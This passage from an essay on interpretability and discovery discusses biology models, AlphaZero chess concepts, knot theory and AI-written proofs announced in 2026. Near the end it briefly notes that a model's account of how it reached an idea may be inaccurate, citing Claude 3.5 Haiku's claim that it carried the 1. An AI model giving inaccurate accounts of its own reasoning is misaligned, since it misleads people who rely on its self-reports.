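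The disagreements are scientifically the most interesting part and the hardest to interpret. An entry that matches nothing in biochemistry could be a discovery or a mistake the network learned to make. Predicting the quality of the model's structures can't fully settle this, because that tests only the model. Researchers could settle it in a laboratory by replacing an amino acid that strongly affects the entry and measuring whether the real protein changes as the entry's description implies.

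Work on genomes has a similar limitation. In 2025 the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, used a sparse autoencoder to find features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, and for stretches of DNA that viruses had left in bacteria. Researchers could recognise these features because biologists had already catalogued what they correspond to. The features are good evidence that the model learned real biology without labels, but biologists did not learn about gene boundaries from them.

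### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a better test of whether people can learn something new from a network. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in its activations that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. They favoured directions more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, to find concepts that might be new to people. They also kept only concepts that another network could learn from example positions.

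Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves in such positions, they tried new ones, and all four did better than before. The researchers didn't have to name or define each concept. The players apparently learned enough from the examples to handle new cases, which is much of what it means to have a concept.

This is the clearest case here of people learning from features they didn't already have words for. The researchers counted AlphaZero's choice of move as the right answer, which is usually safe in chess, where its strength is well established, but would be circular in biology. Four players are also too few to tell how much of the improvement came from the particular concepts and how much from practice or getting used to AlphaZero's style. Still, the result counts against the idea that people can't learn a feature until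 they have a word for it. The players learned about chess itself, though their improvement also suggests that the directions in AlphaZero's activations were meaningful.

### Proofs that anyone can check

Mathematics has an advantage over chess and biology because a proof can establish a result no matter where the idea came from. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) uses this point to argue that opacity is often harmless. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they establish whether the ideas are true. Duede thinks opacity causes trouble mainly when scientists treat a network's output as a finding in its own right.

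Duede's example concerns knots, which mathematicians describe with both geometric and algebraic quantities. They suspected a connection between the two but did not know precisely what it was. Researchers trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity called the signature from a list of geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, so there was probably a connection.

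The researchers then measured how sensitive the network's loss was to each geometric quantity. Three stood out: the real and imaginary parts of a number μ, called the meridional translation, and a number λ, called the longitudinal translation. Mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = real part of λ/μ

They conjectured a relationship between this slope and the signature, and eventually proved a theorem about it. The relationship was new, although the network's inputs all had names already. The theorem is about knots, so it would be true even if the attribution scores had been misleading. They didn't need to know how the network combined λ and μ, or whether any of its activations represented the slope.

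In this case, people still had to turn the network's hint into a concept. In 2022, Boge expected this to remain their job, because networks could find significant features but could not describe the concepts behind them in language. Boge thought the danger was greatest when a network trained without labels made an unexpected discovery in a field where existing theories had no suitable concepts.

By late 2026, AI systems were writing up mathematical discoveries themselves. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) recounts in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" that on November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a matrix, a close relative of the determinant, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. Both come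 with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

People can study the proof to learn why the theorem is true, and run the checker if they doubt it. AlphaFold2's predictions come with no such argument. AI proofs can also contain ideas that are new to people. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another famous problem. In "The Mathocalypse", Aaronson (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Moshkovitz could recognise this from the proof alone. In mathematics, Boge's expectation has turned out to be wrong, at least for models that learned from human language.

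But a proof doesn't explain how the model found the theorem. It doesn't show which internal features led the model to try the new construction, or what in the training data produced those features. Even if the model described how it had the idea, the description might be no more accurate than Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1. Lean checks only the mathematics, so it couldn't verify that description.

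On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026), in "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...". Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in "New Math from OpenAI", adds that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Each correct proof shows why its theorem holds, but the proofs together do not explain why the model made progress on these problems and not on the rest. Explaining that would require knowing more about what the model had learned. That explanation hardly matters to most mathematicians, but it does matter to someone who wants to predict what such a model will be able to do.
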